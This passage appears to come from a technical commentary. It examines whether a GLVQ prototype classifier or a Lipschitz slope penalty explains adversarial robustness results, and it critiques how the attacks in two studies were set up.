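The results depend heavily on the settings. In an earlier conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, two of the three authors, Khalid and Paaßen, used L = 1 and tested only single-step attacks. They reported that GLVQ with the slope penalty was consistently the most robust on all three datasets. In the later study, the penalty has almost no effect when L is above about 0.7. That study also reports that in preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attacker's loss mistakenly included the slope penalty, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

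### Is the prototype classifier or the slope responsible?

Khan's group conclude that the choice of classifier mattered more than the slope penalty. Without the penalty, GLVQ was more robust than the linear layer and the SVM. They attribute this to GLVQ's margin, which they say a linear layer with softmax lacks.

But GLVQ had one prototype per class in these experiments, so it was also a linear classifier of the features. The distance from the features to the boundary is as easy to compute for an ordinary linear layer as for GLVQ. Since the features were identical, the real differences in robustness must come from where each method put its boundaries, and GLVQ may have placed them better.

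The attacks may account for another part of the difference. The single-step and PGD attacks used cross-entropy against the linear layer and the SVM, but they used GLVQ's own loss against the prototypes. Carlini and Wagner's attack doesn't use cross-entropy and also needed larger changes to fool GLVQ on CIFAR-10, which suggests the advantage isn't entirely due to the loss. The study did not use AutoAttack, and each attack had only one random start.

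The shared features would allow a more direct test. Someone could rewrite GLVQ as a linear layer with weights 2w_j and offsets −‖w_j‖², then attack all three classifiers with the same scale-free loss. They could also check whether images that fool one classifier fool the other two. If GLVQ were still more robust than the others, the likely explanation would be better boundaries.
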